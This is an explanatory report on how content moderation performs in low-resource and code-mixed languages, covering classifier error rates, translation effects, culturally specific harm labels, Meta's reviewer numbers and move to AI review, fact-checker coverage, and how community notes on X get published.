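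The model was mBERT, a small multilingual language model that the researchers had fine-tuned on English hate speech. It allowed any text scoring below 0.031, flagged any above 0.80 and sent the rest to human review. The researchers had chosen these cut-offs on separate English texts, to minimise human review while limiting how often the model wrongly allowed or flagged a text. They also tested a version entirely in Tamil.

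| | English | Tamil-English | Tamil |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent to human review | 13.8% | 29.7% | 63.7% |
| Harmless texts flagged | 6.9% | 10.4% | 6.0% |
| Hateful texts allowed | 4.0% | 1.1% | 0.9% |
| Decisions that differed from English | – | 26.5% | 55.7% |

Switching from English to Tamil-English would raise the number of posts needing review from 1,380 to 2,970 per 10,000. About a third of the harmless texts that passed in English went to review in the Tamil-English version. One text saying there was nothing bad about being a Muslim went from review to an automatic flag.

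The model let less hate through in mixed Tamil-English text because it was less certain and sent more of the text to reviewers. This protects people only if the platform has enough reviewers who can read such text. If the platform had staffed for the rate at which English text is sent to review, more than half of the queue would go unreviewed.

The result depended heavily on the model. With MetaHateBERT, another hate-speech model, 61% of decisions changed, and the share of harmless texts flagged rose from 3% to 44%. Both models are far weaker than current large ones, so these figures are poor predictors of a current model's performance. The mechanism could still affect any system whose operators set its cut-offs using English text.

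Software wrote the mixed versions, and the researchers discarded about a quarter of them as unsuitable. Some of the rest are clumsy. For example, the mixed version of a sentence calling Pacific Islanders an indigenous racial group puts "indigenous" at the end. Odd phrasing, rather than code-switching, may therefore have caused some of the changed decisions.

### Translation

A developer can translate posts into English instead of training a classifier in each language, but the decision then depends on the translation. In the Urdu test by Kara-Isitt and colleagues, where each model translated the posts itself, between 15.9% and 31.6% of labels changed, depending on the model. Between 2.4% and 9.9% of posts were labelled harmful in English but normal in Urdu.

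Some of these differences come from the translation rather than from how well the model handles Urdu. The researchers retranslated 125 posts with both Google Translate and NLLB, Meta's open translation model, and the same classifier gave the two versions the same label only 77–86% of the time. *A Survey of Toxicity Detection and Mitigation Strategies for Multilingual Language Models* (2026) warns that translation can introduce toxic content as well as hide it, and that dialects and mixed text are especially prone to errors. Translating first can still work better than using a weak classifier on the original text, but *Translate, then Detect* (2025) found that the benefit depends strongly on translation quality.

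Developers translate English training data into other languages, which introduces phrases that speakers don't use. Indonesian annotators told Ng and colleagues that some test sentences sounded unnatural because they followed the English word for word, and that certain insults do not translate. Kenyan researchers told Shahid and colleagues that Google Translate tends to use outdated forms of Sheng, a slang that mixes Swahili and English, instead of current ones.

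### Whose idea of harm?

Even a perfect translation can carry over the wrong idea of what is harmful. In the United States, "dawg" is a friendly word for a companion, but a Swahili researcher said it is disrespectful to call someone this in Kenya. "Fat" is an insult in the United States, while the same researcher said that many Africans associate it with beauty and wealth. Perspective, Google's toxicity-scoring tool, applied the American meanings.

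Such mistakes can affect the training data for new classifiers. Researchers with little money for annotation often use toxicity tools to choose which posts people label. If the tool scores a Kenyan insult as friendly, no annotator sees it and the new classifier does not learn to detect it.

The harm categories may also be imported. Azime and colleagues note that existing English-language lists of harms were not designed with African contexts as a main concern. For their own test, they combined such lists with an African policy framework and advice from two specialists in AI governance in Africa.

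Classifiers learn from the labels annotators give, and annotators who do not know the context can mislabel text even when the categories are suitable. A Tamil researcher described "shuttlecock" as a slur against Muslim women who wear a burka. An outsider would probably label it as a badminton term. The same researcher said that gig workers, who are usually men, would rate "you are my sweetheart" as harmless, whereas women who had received such messages recognised it as part of a pattern of harassment.

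Local annotators can disagree too. One interviewee described a word that means "I could not recognise you" in one region and "to neglect someone" in another. Most training methods keep only one label per post, so one region's reading disappears. *Majority Vote Silences Minority Values* (2026) examined this problem in an English hate-speech dataset. Three corrections applied after annotation failed to recover accuracy on the contested posts.

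### Who controls the data

Researchers outside social media companies often cannot get the posts they need to build better tools. Shahid and colleagues' interviewees noted that Meta had closed CrowdTangle, a tool for studying public posts, and that TikTok gave data access only to researchers in the United States and Europe. A TikTok employee said companies had become more cautious about sharing data after ChatGPT appeared, because they wanted it for their own language models. Some researchers gave up studying online harm in their regions. Others copied posts by hand or asked people to donate WhatsApp messages, which took a long time and often produced datasets too small for training.

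Money is another obstacle. Quechua researchers relied on volunteers and needed months to label a dataset, and Swahili researchers could not buy suitable chips in Kenya or Tanzania. Startups said large companies wanted their tools and data only for free.

Shahid and colleagues argue that the shortage of data results partly from institutional choices. Companies hold large numbers of posts in these languages but earn little from the countries where people speak them, so they have little incentive to pay for annotation or specialised tools. A former Meta employee said the company's safety team had prioritised the United States. The researchers also trace the shortage to colonial governments, which suppressed local languages and left them with fewer written and digital resources.

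Because the outside researchers were describing their own work, their interviews are good evidence of what holds them back. The interviews are weaker evidence of why companies act as they do, and they cannot show how many errors each cause produces. The platforms' own classifiers more plausibly fail because of low investment and poor labels. Restricted access to data does not explain their failures, since the industry interviewees said they could get data easily.

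Other evidence supports the institutional argument. Kara-Isitt and colleagues checked all 205 papers from nine years of a leading workshop on online abuse and found none devoted to Urdu, which has 246 million speakers, but three or four that dealt with Dutch. The Nepali tokeniser fault also looks more like neglect than a shortage of data, because OpenAI was already using a better rule.

### Would more data be enough?

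A lack of data does not fully explain these failures, because classifiers also do poorly on some varieties of English. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* describes a 2019 study by Sap and colleagues, in which classifiers were up to twice as likely to label tweets offensive if they were in African American English. Davidson and colleagues found a similar bias in classifiers trained on five Twitter datasets. The labels were partly at fault, because annotators called fewer tweets offensive when Sap's team told them the likely dialect.

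The problem has persisted in widely used tools. *How AI Fails* (Ghimire, 2025) found that one open toxicity model scored African American English as 1.8 times as toxic, on average, as standard American English, though differences in the texts' topics could explain part of the gap.

*Policy Over Purpose* (Chance and Chang, 2026) tested eight language models on 300 posts containing slurs that some members of the targeted groups have reclaimed to express pride or friendship. Annotators from those groups judged whether each use was reclaimed or derogatory. The models' agreement with the annotators ranged from −0.10 to 0.30, where 0 is the level expected by chance, and was lowest for the slur reclaimed within Black communities. WildGuard, a guard model rather than a platform classifier, flagged every reclaimed use. The models, which include GPT-4o and Llama 3, are no longer current, so newer ones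 may do better.

These results show that a large amount of English text is not enough, but the right examples might still help. *Harm Is Behavioural, Moderation Is Lexical* cites an earlier test in which four classifiers handled harmless swearing almost perfectly but got only 18–40% of harmless reclaimed slurs right. It suggests that the training data contained many examples of harmless swearing but few of slurs used in solidarity. On this view, African American English also lacks data, specifically harmless posts that are correctly labelled.

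Including a language in the training data does not guarantee good results either. The same paper tested whether models could rank hateful statements without slurs or swearing above harmless posts that resemble hate, such as those that quote hate speech to condemn it. PolyGuard's AUC averaged 0.81 across nine languages but was only 0.59 in Arabic and 0.54 in romanised Hindi, though its developers had trained it on both languages. The Arabic score was low even though Arabic has far more text online than Hausa or Quechua.

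More data would almost certainly help where there is none, as with self-harm in Hausa. But if a company bought a million Hausa posts and had them labeled by people who did not know the slang or the local politics, its classifier would probably repeat the mistakes that English classifiers make with African American English.

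## Who reviews posts in these languages, and what changes when AI replaces reviewers?

Human reviewers correct classifiers' mistakes and supply labels for training new ones, so when a language has few competent reviewers, more mistakes go uncorrected and fewer labels are available for training. Platforms rarely disclose how many reviewers they have in each language. The main exception is the European Union, where the law requires the largest platforms to publish the numbers for the bloc's 24 official languages. Most of these languages have far more text and better tools than Hausa or Quechua, and they probably have more reviewers too.

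### Reviewers per language in Europe

Meta's *Digital Services Act Transparency Report for Facebook* (2025) lists 7,932 reviewers for Facebook and Instagram in the first half of that year. About two-thirds worked in Spanish (3,045) or Portuguese (2,154). Latvian and Estonian had three reviewers each, Maltese had one and Irish had none.

The table compares some of these numbers with monthly Facebook users in the main countries where each language is spoken. The last column gives the share of automated removals on Facebook that Meta later reversed.

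| Language | Reviewers | Facebook users | Users per reviewer | Automated removals reversed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Croatian | 56 | 2.3 million | 41,000 | 6.8% |
| Slovak | 69 | 3.3 million | 48,000 | 9.8% |
| German | 635 | 37.1 million | 58,000 | 18.5% |
| Italian | 343 | 36.5 million | 106,000 | 23.1% |
| Polish | 135 | 24.5 million | 181,000 | 9.7% |
| Danish | 23 | 4.4 million | 191,000 | 16.2% |
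| Lithuanian | 11 | 2.2 million | 200,000 | 8.0% |
| Latvian | 3 | 1.1 million | 367,000 | 10.2% |

Small languages do not always have the fewest reviewers per user. Slovak has more than German, and it has 23 times as many reviewers as Latvian for three times as many users. The comparison is rough because Meta counts users by country, not by language. Many people in Latvia post in Russian, which is not an official EU language and so does not appear in the reviewer count. Meta also has about 4,600 reviewers worldwide for content such as nudity, which they can judge without knowing any particular language.

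The Spanish and Portuguese totals are hard to interpret because Meta describes its teams for these languages as providing global coverage, so they may also handle posts from Latin America. *Language Disparities in Moderation Workforce Allocation by Social Media Platforms* compares reviewer numbers at six companies, including Meta, TikTok and YouTube, with estimates of how much people post in each language. It found far fewer reviewers per unit of content in Spanish, Portuguese and Arabic than in English. On the smaller platforms, millions of EU users had no reviewer for their national language.

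The reversal rates are a poor guide to accuracy. Irish had no reviewers but had one of the lowest rates, 6.3%. Meta usually reverses a removal only after someone complains and someone recognises the mistake, so a low rate can mean either few mistakes or few corrections. Meta calls the rate only an approximate indicator, since it misses errors that are never reversed and includes reversals that do not correct errors.

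For languages other than the EU's 24 official ones, the report mentions "additional language-based content reviewers" but gives no numbers. There are therefore no figures for Catalan, Turkish, Arabic or Russian, which all have many speakers in the EU, or for any African or Indigenous American language. Meta says it covers over 80 languages worldwide but doesn't name them.

Meta reported about 7,700 EU moderators in March 2026 and about 5,900 in its report on the first half of the year, a drop of 23%, according to Social Media Today, a trade news site. These totals don't show how the cuts affected small languages. Meta could have made all the cuts in Spanish and Portuguese. It could also dismiss every Latvian, Estonian and Maltese reviewer, seven people on the 2025 figures, without visibly changing the total.

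### Judging videos by their pictures

Reviewers may not understand the posts they are assigned. Bereket Tsegay, an Amharic speaker, reviewed TikTok videos in Kenya, including videos in Luo, Kikuyu, Dinka and dozens of other languages he didn't speak. He usually left a video up if nothing in it looked wrong and nobody had reported it, and took it down if many people had reported it.

The Christian Science Monitor published Tsegay's account in March 2026, and *Africa has 2,000 languages. AI content moderation knows fewer than 20* (Chamisa, 2026) retells it. Chamisa founded a company that builds moderation tools for African languages and so has a commercial interest in the problem. A profile by the Platform Cooperativism Consortium supports the basic facts of Tsegay's job at the outsourcing company Teleperformance and describes Tsegay as a union organiser there.

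Another former TikTok moderator, Gadear Ayed, described the same practice in Mozilla Foundation's *Disinformation on TikTok Gaslights Political Tensions Ahead of Kenya's 2022 Elections*. Ayed says moderators commonly received videos in languages they did not understand and sometimes had to judge them by the images alone. Two moderators' accounts are too few to establish how common this was. TikTok told the Monitor that it uses technology and human moderators across many languages, but declined to say which African languages its AI tools cover.

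Under Tsegay's method, a video with a spoken call for violence over ordinary street footage stays up if nobody reports it, and a harmless video comes down if enough of its author's opponents report it. If a company then trains software on these decisions, the software may learn to treat unpopular videos as violations.

Better routing can prevent some of these errors. Meta says it has introduced a system that sends Arabic posts to the moderators most likely to understand the dialect, according to Bot Mutiny's *Meta Employees Tell Guardian of AI Moderation Concerns* (2026). This helps only if the company employs people who know the dialect.

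Reviewers who know the language may have about a minute for each decision. Hellerstein (2023) interviewed an Ethiopian former moderator, called Wabe in the article, for *In Nairobi's Silicon Savanna, African workers are taking on Big Tech*. Wabe worked in Nairobi for Sama, the contractor that did most of Facebook's moderation for Africa, and earned less than two dollars an hour. He had 60 to 70 seconds per item, which allows 410 to 480 decisions in an eight-hour shift without breaks. At that pace, Meta's three Latvian reviewers could together judge at most about 1,440 items a day.

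In January 2022, Wabe opened a livestream of a massacre in Ethiopia and recognised friends among the victims. When he asked for a five-minute break, his supervisor refused. He said dozens of former colleagues now have post-traumatic stress disorder.

A company that relies on contractors can also lose a whole team's language expertise when it changes contractors. In *Content moderation*, Gebrekidan (2024) describes losing her job in Nairobi in January 2023, when Meta ended its contract with Sama and 260 moderators were laid off. Another contractor, Majorel, took over the work. Moderators who are suing Meta say they were barred from reapplying. If they are right, Facebook lost many of its most experienced reviewers of African languages at once.

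### Myanmar, Sri Lanka and Ethiopia

The best-known failures in reviewing posts in these languages happened before language models. In 2018, a year after more than 700,000 Rohingya fled Myanmar, Reuters found at least 1,000 Facebook posts in Burmese attacking the Rohingya and other Muslims. Anti-Muslim posts in Sinhala also spread on Facebook that year during deadly riots in Sri Lanka. A consultancy hired by Meta later found that Meta had only two people to review Sinhala content. APC, a network that campaigns on digital rights, recounts both cases in *Meta's AI ambitions and platform integrity in South Asia*.

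Reuters found hateful posts in Burmese on the platform, and the consultancy found that hardly anyone at Facebook was assigned to read Sinhala. Neither finding shows how much violence more reviewers would have prevented. The United Nations said Facebook had played a "determining role" in spreading hatred of the Rohingya, but a post can reach millions of people because nobody removes it, because the ranking algorithm shows it to more people, or both. More reviewers who read Burmese would have directly addressed only the first cause.

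During the war in northern Ethiopia from 2020 to 2022, Facebook had Ethiopian reviewers in Nairobi, including Wabe. His account shows that software sometimes sent violent footage to a reviewer who understood it, but it can't show how many posts in Amharic or Tigrinya never reached such a reviewer, or how widely Facebook's ranking spread those posts.

Complaints continued after the war. An Ethiopian feminist, who fled to Kenya in November 2024 after threats on TikTok, said the company "abysmally fails" to moderate Amharic, Tigrinya and Oromo, according to The Star's *Online threats in Ethiopia reveal content moderation failures* (2025). A disinformation researcher in Ethiopia told Poynter (2025) that Meta's and X's efforts in local languages had not been effective. These accounts suggest the problem continues, but they do not measure its size.

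### Meta's switch to language models

In March 2026, Meta said it would deploy more advanced AI systems across its apps over the next few years and rely less on outside contractors. Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) names Accenture among the companies that have supplied reviewers. Meta said people would still make the highest-risk decisions, such as those on appeals against disabled accounts.

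Meta says it covers 98% of people online, compared with about 80 languages before. The first figure is a share of people and the second is a number of languages, so we can't tell how many languages Meta has added. If six billion people are online, the remaining 2% is 120 million people. The number whose first language is missing could be much larger, since a Quechua speaker who also knows Spanish may count as covered even if the systems can't read Quechua.

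The Financial Times reported on June 25 that Meta aims to replace over 90% of human review for some types of content, and that language models had already replaced about half of human review requests. The headline of Hutchinson's *Meta plans to replace 90% of content review staff with AI* (2026) makes the target sound more drastic by applying the 90% to staff, although the article itself describes review tasks. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* specifies that the target applies only to certain types of content.

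The summaries also disagree about when AI took over the first half of these requests at Meta. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* says 2025, while a Chinese summary, 凤凰网科技's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026), says 2026. If it was 2026, the change took less than six months, which would fit employees' complaints that the rollout was too fast.

The effect on low-resource languages depends heavily on which content types Meta automates. In the EU in the first half of 2025, software made 94% of Facebook's removals for nudity, but only 49% for hateful conduct, 15% for bullying and 11% for violence and incitement. Reviewers usually have to understand the words to judge the last three categories, which made up half of the removals that software did not make. Meta would therefore probably struggle to replace half of human review without automating some of this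 content. This is an inference from removals in the EU. Reviewers also check advertisements and posts that they leave up, and the mix may differ outside Europe.

There are good reasons to automate some of the work. A model can check footage of beheadings without being traumatised, and much of this footage can be judged regardless of language. AI could also help in a crisis. Meta says it can quickly move reviewers to a country where demand surges, but it can hardly do this for a language with only three reviewers. A model that handles the language well could process ten times the usual number of posts that same day.

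Cost is a weaker reason to replace reviewers with AI in small languages. The Financial Times' sources expected the replacement to save Meta billions of dollars a year, though Meta disputes that this is the motive. Meta had a total of 18 reviewers for Latvian, Estonian, Lithuanian and Maltese in 2025, so it could keep them all and still save almost as much. The same is probably true of many African languages, for which the company could keep a small team to check the model's decisions.

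Companies other than Meta are also cutting these jobs. RMIT's *The Repost* (2026) reports that social media companies are replacing many moderators with AI and that TikTok announced in July that it planned to cut 300 jobs.

### Employees' complaints and Meta's figures

Unnamed Meta employees told the Guardian in November about AI errors in languages other than English. They blamed the loss of reviewers as well as the software. One said they had several times gone to raise a problem with a moderation team and found the whole team gone. Another said Meta was removing both low-paid contractors, such as those in Kenya, and the full-time staff who handled complex cases.

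Accounts of the scale of the cuts differ. Dupré describes teams left with two-thirds or half of their former staff, but according to the Guardian passage quoted by Heer (2026) in *Meta Insiders Concerned Over A.I. Content Moderation Push*, some teams had lost half or two-thirds of theirs.

The employees' claims about languages are plausible because classifiers often do worse outside English, but the published accounts contain no error counts. A rise in account takedowns doesn't prove the claims either. The campaign group Repro Uncensored recorded 657 account takedown incidents on Meta's platforms in the first half of 2026, up from 210 in all of 2025, but Bot Mutiny points out that the Guardian's report doesn't show how many involved AI. Meta said it made most of the takedowns in Brazil to comply with court orders or electoral rules.

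Meta said in its response that in its latest tests, AI made 13% fewer mistakes than humans and found 10% more violations. But the Financial Times had reported both figures in June, shortly after Meta told staff to switch from Google's Gemini to its own model, Muse Spark. Meta may have retested and got the same results, but it has not said which model the figures describe or which languages it tested.

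The improvement is also modest in absolute terms. If human reviewers are wrong about nine of every 100 posts they remove, which is about the error rate Meta reports for Facebook's software and reviewers combined, a 13% reduction would bring this down to about eight. If Meta means that the error rate fell by 13%, the total number of mistakes would still rise if the systems made over 15% more decisions than the reviewers had. Meta's figure is therefore compatible with one employee's warning that faster systems can make mistakes on a greater scale.

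An average error rate can hide a large rise in errors in low-resource languages. In a hypothetical test, human reviewers are wrong 10% of the time in every language, and 2% of the decisions concern low-resource languages.

| | Decisions | Human mistakes | AI mistakes |
|---|---|---|---|
| Major languages | 98,000 | 9,800 | 8,330 |
| Low-resource languages | 2,000 | 200 | 400 |
| All languages | 100,000 | 10,000 | 8,730 |

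If the AI made 13% fewer mistakes overall but twice as many in low-resource languages, Meta's statement and the employees' complaints would both be accurate. The published average would be the same if the largest gains were instead in low-resource languages.

Meta's figures vary widely by type of content. In early tests on adult sexual solicitation, the systems caught twice as many violations as review teams and cut the rate of mistakes by more than 60%. If the later average included this category, the systems must have improved by less than 13% in some other categories, and could have got worse in some.

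Meta does not appear to have published error rates by language for the new systems. In *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), Meta promises accuracy benchmarks for every model and continuous monitoring, but gives no results for individual languages. The closest figures are the 2025 reversal rates for the EU's official languages, which predate the March announcement and do not count harmful posts that the software missed. An overall rate can hide large differences between languages. Meta reversed 4.1% of automated actions on Facebook and Instagram combined, but for Facebook posts alone, the rate across the 24 languages ranged from 5.9% in Slovenian to 24.7% in Maltese. The overall rate is probably lower because it covers both apps and more kinds of content.

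Meta says it compares each AI system with the company's most experienced reviewers before deploying it. This works well for German or Spanish. In a language with only one reviewer, if that person and the model disagree, either could be wrong. In a language with none, Meta would have to hire someone before it could make the comparison. So dismissing the last Hausa reviewers would remove the people best placed to notice if the Hausa model was failing.

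An AI system also doesn't need to be very accurate to do better than human reviewers who were guessing. One that understood even part of a Kikuyu video would probably have judged it better than Tsegay could by looking at the pictures and counting the reports. Review in languages like Kikuyu may therefore improve with automation, even if the system makes many more mistakes in them than in English. Replacing reviewers is riskier in languages that had competent ones, such as Amharic.

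## Do fact-checkers and community notes reach smaller language communities?

When a false claim breaks no platform rule, it is up to fact-checkers or other users to correct it. Professional fact-checkers publish in about 70 languages, some of which have only one certified organisation. Five languages accounted for over 90% of community notes on X in 2024–25, although volunteers write and rate the notes and could in principle do so in any language.

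### Where fact-checkers work

On June 1, 2026, a Duke University research centre that tracks fact-checkers counted 437 active projects in 116 countries and 70 languages (Ryan, *2026 census*, 2026). Meta said it had reviewers in about ten more languages than that.

In *Community Notes*, Stewart, Greenwold and Marselo (2025) counted 185 organisations that held or were renewing certification from the International Fact-Checking Network, which sets standards for the profession. Fifty-nine publish mainly in English. Another 24 are each the only certified organisation in their main language, and the other 102 publish mainly in the remaining 23 languages. None of the 185 publishes mainly in Urdu, despite its many speakers.

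This count understates coverage, because many organisations also publish in a second language. In the International Fact-Checking Network's *State of the Fact-Checkers Report 2025* (2026), a survey of 141 organisations, 36% said they regularly published in more than one language and another 25% said they did so occasionally.

Counts of fact-checking projects by country overstate their reach into smaller language communities. Fact-checking projects opened in the Democratic Republic of the Congo and South Sudan in 2025, but one new project can't cover the dozens of languages people speak in either country. More than a third of the surveyed organisations had five or fewer full-time employees, so a language may have only a handful of professional fact-checkers.

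### From claim to correction

Language can be an obstacle at every step of fact-checking: finding a false claim, seeing whether anyone has already debunked it, investigating it if not, and getting the correction to the people who saw the claim.

Fact-checkers in Meta's programme get some claims to check from the company's software and user reports, and find others themselves. If the software handles Amharic badly, they have to do more of the searching. Chamisa recounts that fact-checkers spent hours tracking Amharic Facebook posts by hand during periods of political tension in Ethiopia.

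Fact-checkers can't search private messages, so some run tiplines, which are accounts on apps such as WhatsApp where people can forward suspicious messages. A tipline is useful in a language that software handles poorly, because a speaker of the language has already picked out the message. But fact-checkers see only what people choose to send, and someone still has to read or listen to it.

The next step is matching the claim to earlier fact-checks, which saves work because false claims often recur. *A Browser-based Open Source Assistant for Multimodal Content Verification* (Milner, Foster and colleagues, 2026) describes a tool that does this, part of a browser plugin with over 140,000 users. It searches a multilingual database of debunked claims using the first 100 characters of a post or article, and shows any match that scores above a threshold. A second service compares more of the text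 with other collections of fact-checks. The tool's interface comes in ten languages, none of them native to sub-Saharan Africa or South Asia, though the matching may work in more.

When such a tool finds nothing for a Hausa post, either the software failed to recognise that an English fact-check deals with the same claim, or nobody has checked the claim. A better model would help only with the first problem. Milner and colleagues surveyed 72 people at a fact-checking conference, who rated their satisfaction with the tool at 3.56 out of 5. This rating can't be used to distinguish between the two problems, because it measures how much people liked the tool rather than how often it found the right fact-check.

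Matching across languages matters most where a language has few fact-checks of its own. People already do it by hand. Stewart and colleagues found that, among non-English notes on X that cited a certified fact-checker, 31% linked to at least one that publishes mainly in another language. The share was 55% for Japanese notes. A fact-check in English can therefore help speakers of other languages with claims that cross borders, such as those about vaccines, but not with local claims, such as a rumour about a clinic in Kano.

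If there is no match, someone has to investigate. This may mean phoning officials, finding the original of a photograph or checking whether AI produced it. Software can help with parts of the job. Milner and colleagues' tool includes a classifier that detects subjective sentences, with an F1 of 0.87 in Turkish, 0.78 in English and 0.74 in German. Another is designed to detect 23 persuasion techniques, such as attacks on someone's reputation, but its macro-F1 averaged only 0.24 across nine languages. Neither classifier is designed to determine whether a claim is true, and the scores are weak evidence of how well such tools would work in Hausa or Quechua.

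Software that tries to reach a verdict needs evidence, and so do volunteers, because raters on X tend to reject notes without reputable links. If a language has few news sites or official documents online, even a model that reads it perfectly may find nothing to cite.

In the International Fact-Checking Network's survey, 37% of organisations named poor support for non-English languages as an obstacle to using AI, behind ethical concerns (54%), cost (49%) and a lack of reliable tools (45%). The figure is probably higher among organisations that work in other languages, because the survey also covers those that publish only in English. More than half of the organisations used AI for translation.

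The last step is getting the fact-check to people. Meta can show a false post to fewer people even if they can't read the attached fact-check, but the fact-check itself helps only those who can. A tipline can send its answer directly to someone who saw the claim, in a voice message if necessary. Radio can reach people who are offline or don't read the language they speak, although a broadcaster can't easily tell whether listeners had heard the false claim.

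In 2025, 28% of the surveyed organisations started or greatly expanded a WhatsApp channel, 19% did so with podcasts or other audio, and 66% worked with media outlets. These figures cover all languages and measure what organisations did, not how many people received corrections, so they are weak evidence that corrections reach Hausa or Quechua speakers.

### Who pays for fact-checking

According to the Duke Reporters' Lab's *2025 census*, Meta's fact-checking programme included nearly 160 projects in early 2025, about a third of all active fact-checking projects. Meta ended the programme in the United States that year. Among surveyed organisations in all countries, the average share of revenue that came from Meta fell from 45.5% in 2024 to 34.3% in 2025, and the share from TikTok fell from 11.9% to 5.1%. The end of USAID, the American aid agency, also reduced media funding in Africa, Asia,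 Latin America and eastern Europe.

Of the organisations that answered a question about their finances, 67% described themselves as vulnerable and 9% as in crisis, defined in the survey as an immediate emergency such as possible closure within six months. Twenty-four organisations are the only certified fact-checker in their language. If 9% of them are also in crisis, about two languages could soon be left without one.

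The number of fact-checking projects has fallen only modestly so far, from a peak of 464 in 2024 to 437 in 2026. Ten projects opened in 2025 and more than 30 stopped. Projects can also do less work without closing, which the total would not show. In 2025, 38% of surveyed organisations cut full-time staff, while 23% added some.

Meta still pays fact-checkers outside the United States. It renewed fact-checkers' contracts for 2026 with less money, according to media reports cited in *Assessing Meta's Plans to Expand Community Notes*, the opinion Meta requested from the Oversight Board. In June, many of the programmes Meta supports abroad were still running "at least for now", according to Jacobson's *At GlobalFact 2026, fact-checkers report challenges, resilience* (2026).

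On September 9, Meta began testing community notes in 16 Spanish-speaking Latin American countries. It hopes notes will make its fact-checking programme unnecessary but has not said when, according to The Straits Times' *Oversight board asks Meta not to replace fact-checking with Community Notes* (2026). The public can't see the test notes, and fact-checking continues in the meantime, as Loupia reports in *Meta teste les Community Notes en Amérique latine* (2026).

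### How a note gets published

Meta modelled its community notes system on X's, and X publishes the data researchers need to study its version. On X, volunteers write notes on posts, and other volunteers rate each note as helpful, somewhat helpful or not helpful. X shows a note to everyone only if people who usually disagree find it helpful. This rule is meant to stop one political side from outvoting the other.

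Andreou and Sirivianos (2026), in *Two Fault Lines*, explain how the system works out who disagrees with whom. From past ratings alone, a model places every rater and every note on a line, with people who rate alike close together. It counts "helpful" as 1, "somewhat helpful" as 0.5 and "not helpful" as 0, and predicts each rating like this:

predicted rating = overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position)

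The last term is positive when the rater and the note are on the same side of the line and negative when they are on opposite sides. It accounts for the support a note gets just because raters share its viewpoint. What remains is the note's helpfulness score, which has to be high enough for X to publish the note.

Suppose ten people rate a note helpful, and the model would otherwise have predicted a rating of 0.5 from each. Using the settings Andreou and Sirivianos give, and setting each rater's viewpoint at +1 or −1, the note's helpfulness score is 0.49 if five raters are on each side and 0.48 if nine are on one side and one is on the other. If all ten are on the same side, the score is 0.08, because the model attributes most of their approval to shared views.

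In this simplified case, a note needs very few ratings from the other side, but in a small language community it might get none because nobody on that side sees it. X's full system also requires minimum numbers of favourable ratings, which are harder to reach with few raters.

### Notes by language on X

Stewart and colleagues analysed all 671,358 notes that people wrote on X between September 2024 and June 2025. They found notes in 79 languages, and 62% of the notes were in English. The table shows eight of the 15 languages with more than 1,000 notes.

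| Language | Note writers | Notes | Share published |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 104,852 | 413,950 | 7.8% |
| Japanese | 11,494 | 58,776 | 11.6% |
| Turkish | 3,819 | 14,621 | 16.5% |
| Polish | 1,357 | 5,523 | 5.8% |
| Arabic | 896 | 2,269 | 7.3% |
| Serbian | 494 | 1,818 | 24.3% |
| Indonesian | 429 | 1,148 | 12.8% |
| Persian | 348 | 1,019 | 10.2% |

Serbian had the highest publication rate of the 15 languages, even though it had fewer than 500 writers. It also had nearly three times as many notes as the 667 in Hindi, Urdu, Tamil, Malayalam, Marathi, Kannada and Telugu combined. X introduced notes in India only in April 2024, which may explain part of the difference. Somali had one note.

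Of the 48 languages with fewer than 100 notes, 42 had none published, but 34 of the 48 had ten notes or fewer. Even if every note were as likely to be published as an English one, a language with ten notes would have none published 44% of the time. The other 14 languages, with between 11 and 99 notes, are better evidence that the system fails in small languages. At least eight of them had none published, which is harder to attribute to chance.

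The larger gap is in how many notes people write. Stewart and colleagues had no count of posts by language, so they could not say whether Somali speakers write few notes for each false post or post little on X. Bilingual users may also write their notes in English. The software that identified the languages is least reliable for the rarest ones, so the smallest counts are rough.

Professional fact-checks seem to help notes get published. X published 12.7% of notes that cited a certified fact-checker and 8.1% of the rest. Among Japanese notes, it published 25% of those that cited one, compared with 12% overall. But the reason may be that people agree more easily about claims that professionals have already debunked, and Italian notes that cited a fact-checker were published slightly less often than average. Only 3.2% of all notes cited a fact-checker, so if a language lost its only one, the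 direct effect on its notes would probably be small, although notes can also rely on fact-checkers' work without linking to it.

### Greek notes and the shortage of raters

Andreou and Sirivianos studied what happens after someone writes a note, using June 2026 data on 2.3 million notes and 213 million ratings. Only 1,921 notes, or 0.08%, were in Greek script. X had published 7.8% of these, compared with 10.9% of all notes.

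Greek notes also got fewer ratings, with a median of 19 against 37 overall. To separate the effect of having few ratings from that of the agreement rule, the researchers grouped notes by number of ratings and found the Greek publication rate in each group. They then calculated what the overall Greek rate would be if Greek notes had the same distribution of rating counts as all notes. The adjusted rate was 11.7%, slightly above the global rate. They conclude that Greek notes lack raters and that the agreement rule itself does not disadvantage them.

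This is plausible, but the single figure makes it look more certain than it is. X published Greek notes with fewer than 100 ratings less often than other notes with similar numbers of ratings. The adjusted average catches up because X published 31% of Greek notes with 100 to 499 ratings, against 18% globally, and there were only 254 such Greek notes. Publication can also bring a note more ratings, so extra raters might not raise the publication rate by as much as the adjustment implies. And the researchers left out notes with fewer than five ratings, which a shortage of raters hurts most.

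Their figures for other languages support the same conclusion. They compared ten language communities, identified roughly by script and accents. Korean had only 916 notes, but X published 14% of them, and the adjusted rate was 23%. The Arabic rate rose from 12% to 18% with the same adjustment. Only Hindi stayed below the global average, at 9.3%, so a shortage of ratings doesn't fully explain its results. Arabic is the only African language among the ten, so applying the finding to Hausa or Somali is an inference.

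X already uses separate models for some regions and languages to make it easier to publish notes where there are few participants, but none of the 149 published Greek notes appeared because of them.

If the main constraint is a shortage of raters, more notes will not help much. X now allows AI systems to write notes, and these could easily produce thousands in Greek or Hausa. The same few raters would have to spread their ratings over more notes, so each note would be less likely to get enough ratings.

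Lowering the threshold for publishing notes in small languages would get more of them published but make the system easier to manipulate. The Oversight Board cites research in which 5–20% of raters, acting together, could suppress helpful notes. For a typical Greek note, with 19 ratings, that is one to four people. Andreou and Sirivianos instead recommend recruiting more raters in these languages, and suggest that machine translation could let people rate notes in languages they don't read. Those raters would be judging the translation, including any errors it introduced.

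### Replacing fact-checkers with notes

In the United States, 1.4 million volunteer contributors to Meta's Community Notes produced just over 50,000 published notes in 18 months, or 0.036 each, as Mündges calculates in *Meta Brings Community Notes to LatAm Without Showing What Success Looks Like* (2026). At that rate, a language with 1,000 contributors would get about two notes a month.

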